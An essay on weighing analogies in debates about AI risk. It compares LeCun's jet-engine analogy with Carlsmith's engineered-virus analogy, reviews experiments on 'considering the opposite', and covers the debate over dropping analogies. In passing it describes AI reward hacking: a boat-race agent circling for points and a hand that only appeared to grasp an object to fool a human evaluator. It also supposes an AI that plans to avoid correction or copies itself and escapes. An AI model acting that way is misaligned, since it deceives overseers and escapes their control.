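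It takes only a minute to imagine that the source supported the opposite conclusion, but most people will sincerely say they would have been just as fair. The test is also imperfect because someone with good evidence for a belief may reasonably put less trust in an analogy that contradicts it. The conclusion may affect that person's overall trust in the analogy, but it shouldn't change the marks on the list. The writer can make the test less hypothetical by looking for a real lesson in the same source that favors the other side.

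### A worked example: aviation and an engineered virus

One rival to LeCun's comparison of AI to jets is the comparison to an engineered virus. In a remark that Barnett quotes, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says the virus is a better analogy for AI, because "if it gets out, it gets harder and harder to contain". Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) similarly warns that an AI skilled at hacking into new computers and copying itself "can spread far and wide".

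The first step is to decide what LeCun is claiming, and he seems to make two claims. According to Fortune (2023), he said in a June 2023 talk that worrying now about the safety of human-level AI is like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. The turbojet example shows that engineers can eventually make something safe even if nobody could have explained beforehand how. This is a claim about what is possible, so hardly any difference between jets and AI weakens it.

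The bolder claim is a forecast that people will find and fix the dangerous faults in advanced AI before any of them causes a global catastrophe. Aviation is a reason to believe this forecast and the virus is a reason to doubt it, so both analogies now have the same role. The table lists four differences that could defeat an analogy used this way and checks both analogies for each one.

| Difference from advanced AI | Aviation, as a reason for confidence | Engineered virus, as a reason for alarm |
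|---|---|---|
| One failure can't spread around the world, whereas an AI's might | Applies, and weakens the analogy | Doesn't apply |
| It can't plan to avoid correction, whereas an AI might | Applies, and weakens the analogy | Applies, but doesn't weaken the analogy |
| Its makers can't improve it through everyday use, whereas AI developers can | Doesn't apply | Applies, and weakens the analogy |
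| It is harmful from the moment it escapes, whereas an AI might not be | Doesn't apply | Applies, and weakens the analogy |

Checking whether a difference is present isn't enough, because the same difference can weaken one analogy's conclusion and strengthen another's, as the second row shows. Neither airplanes nor viruses can plan. If AI can, it will be harder to correct than an airplane, so the aviation analogy is too reassuring. It will also be harder to contain than a virus, which strengthens Carlsmith's conclusion. A pessimist who counts this difference against the aviation analogy but not the virus analogy is therefore applying one standard. A skeptic may do the same with a difference that makes AI safer than jets.

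The biggest problem with the aviation analogy is that flying became safe through trial and error, which, as Time's editors noted, killed thousands of passengers. That process wouldn't work for AI if a single failure could kill nearly everyone.

LeCun's answer is to hard-wire an AI's objectives so that it cannot produce anything that violates its guardrails. That might work, but the history of jets is no evidence that it will, because nobody made jets safe that way. He adds that designing the guardrails is somewhat similar to designing laws for people, which is not very reassuring, since people are good at finding loopholes. A hard-wired rule might be impossible to break and still allow something its designers never thought of.

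The virus analogy's biggest problem is in the last row. The analogy starts with something harmful that has already escaped, so it provides no evidence about how often an AI will be harmful or how often one will escape. Someone who expects engineers to prevent nearly all such cases can accept everything Carlsmith says about containment and still not be very worried.

Both sources also contain lessons for the other side, which makes the last step easier. According to *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, decades of effort have greatly reduced the rate of accidents in labs that handle pathogens. A pessimist who says this is irrelevant because AI companies aren't biology labs should be equally doubtful about comparing AI to an escaped virus. A skeptic who relies on aviation's present safety record should also take its early crashes seriously and expect AI to harm many people before it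 becomes safe. The skeptic could reply that developers can test AI without putting the public at risk, but would then have to show that those tests reveal the faults that could harm people.

After this analysis, a writer might conclude that aviation is a fair guide to faults that do limited damage and show up in everyday use, such as a chatbot that gives bad legal advice. The virus is a better guide to what happens after a harmful AI that can copy itself has escaped. The skeptic and the pessimist mainly disagree about how likely such an escape is, and they need evidence about AI to settle that.

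### Experiments on considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested whether people judge more fairly when prompted to consider possibilities that conflict with their beliefs. Francis Bacon had noticed centuries earlier that people tend to neglect such possibilities, and Lord and his coauthors suspected that this one failure causes several biases.

Lord and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 150 people. One was about how people interpret new evidence on social issues, and the other about how they check their impressions of someone's personality. The experimenters got some participants to consider the opposite, either by telling them to or by using materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. For comparison, they told other participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

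In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair did. A wish to please the experimenters doesn't easily explain this, because telling people to be unbiased makes it more obvious what the experimenters hope to see. The result fits Taber and Lodge's finding that students told to set their feelings aside still preferred arguments for their own side. So a writer who only resolves to be fair to the other side's analogies will probably not achieve much.

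The experiments support the last two steps of the procedure most. Writing down a rival analogy is much like using materials that make the opposite more noticeable, and imagining that the source pointed the other way follows the explicit instruction. But the participants weren't judging analogies, and most of them presumably hadn't spent years defending their opinions in public.

The case for writing the list in advance rests on reasoning, not on these experiments. Sieck and Schooler's study is a reason for caution, since people who wrote down their reasons became worse at telling superficial similarity from real similarity. Those people were explaining how well two stories matched, whereas a writer who follows the procedure decides what would count as a bad match before comparing anything. Deciding first may avoid the problem, but this would be worth testing.

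### Whether to give up analogies altogether

Barnett would prefer that people mostly stop relying on analogies and argue about AI directly. He says that even when the basic idea behind an analogy is worth understanding, the analogy comes with "a giant heap of additional speculation". He accepts analogies as explanations, but considers them weak arguments until someone has searched for all the relevant past cases, including the inconvenient ones, and worked out how often each outcome occurred.

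Carlsmith's report is a good example of how an argument can use analogies without depending on them. One of its themes is that rewarding a rough measure of what you want can produce something you don't want. Railroad builders paid by the mile lay unnecessary track, and people paid a bounty for dead cobras breed cobras. Carlsmith also describes AIs behaving this way, which addresses the objection that an AI isn't a greedy contractor. One AI was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, and it learned to drive in circles hitting the same blocks. Another learned to move its hand so that it only looked to a human as if it were grasping an object.

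With these examples, the argument no longer depends on the cobras. Carlsmith admits that such faults are generally easy to fix in weak systems, but argues that they get harder to fix as AI gets better at finding solutions its developers didn't anticipate. Skeptics can dispute that step without discussing cobras. He also mentions human evolution, but as an example of how selection can produce minds with other goals, and he says that how often this will happen is an open empirical question.

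Manheim thought that the "straightforward extrapolation" in Barnett's post wasn't a real alternative to analogies, since it had no explicit model or concrete predictions. He pointed out that the word "straightforward" contains a metaphor. It suggests that continuing a straight line is simpler or better justified than following an exponential curve or expecting a sudden break. Someone who extrapolates also has to choose which trend to continue and for how long. This is much like choosing a source for an analogy, because it assumes that the future will resemble one part of the past more than another.

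Manheim is right about this, but his objection is to Barnett's forecast and doesn't refute the advice. A person can criticize analogies without having a finished model to replace them. An extrapolation with numbers and dates also has an advantage, because people can later check whether it was correct. It is much harder to say what would show that a comparison between AI and a chimpanzee had failed.

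Leong objected for a different reason. He argued that most people need something concrete to hold on to, so anyone who gives up analogies will lose the public debate to those who keep using them. Another reader doubted that anyone could write a short, vivid message about AI risk for the general public without an analogy. They may be right, but they are mostly defending the use of analogies to explain things, which Barnett allows. Analogies become a problem when one that got people's attention becomes their reason for believing the conclusion.

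A commenter on the same post suggested a compromise in which people may use analogies freely but should treat them as weak evidence, below models and reference classes. A reference class deserves more weight than an analogy only to the extent that it is uncontroversial, so two people playing reference class tennis are just exchanging analogies. It is fine to answer one analogy with another, as long as both people soon move on to discussing how each resembles AI and how it differs.

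This ranking is a sensible default, but it isn't always right. Hanson's two models of economic history, for example, fit the same data almost equally well but allowed for very different futures. A model like that can be less trustworthy than a modest analogy whose causes we understand. There is also no uncontroversial reference class for an AI catastrophe, so in the most important disputes people have to choose between analogies and models. Before ranking a model higher, a reader should ask how much of its answer comes from measurements and how much from its author's assumptions about what AI resembles.
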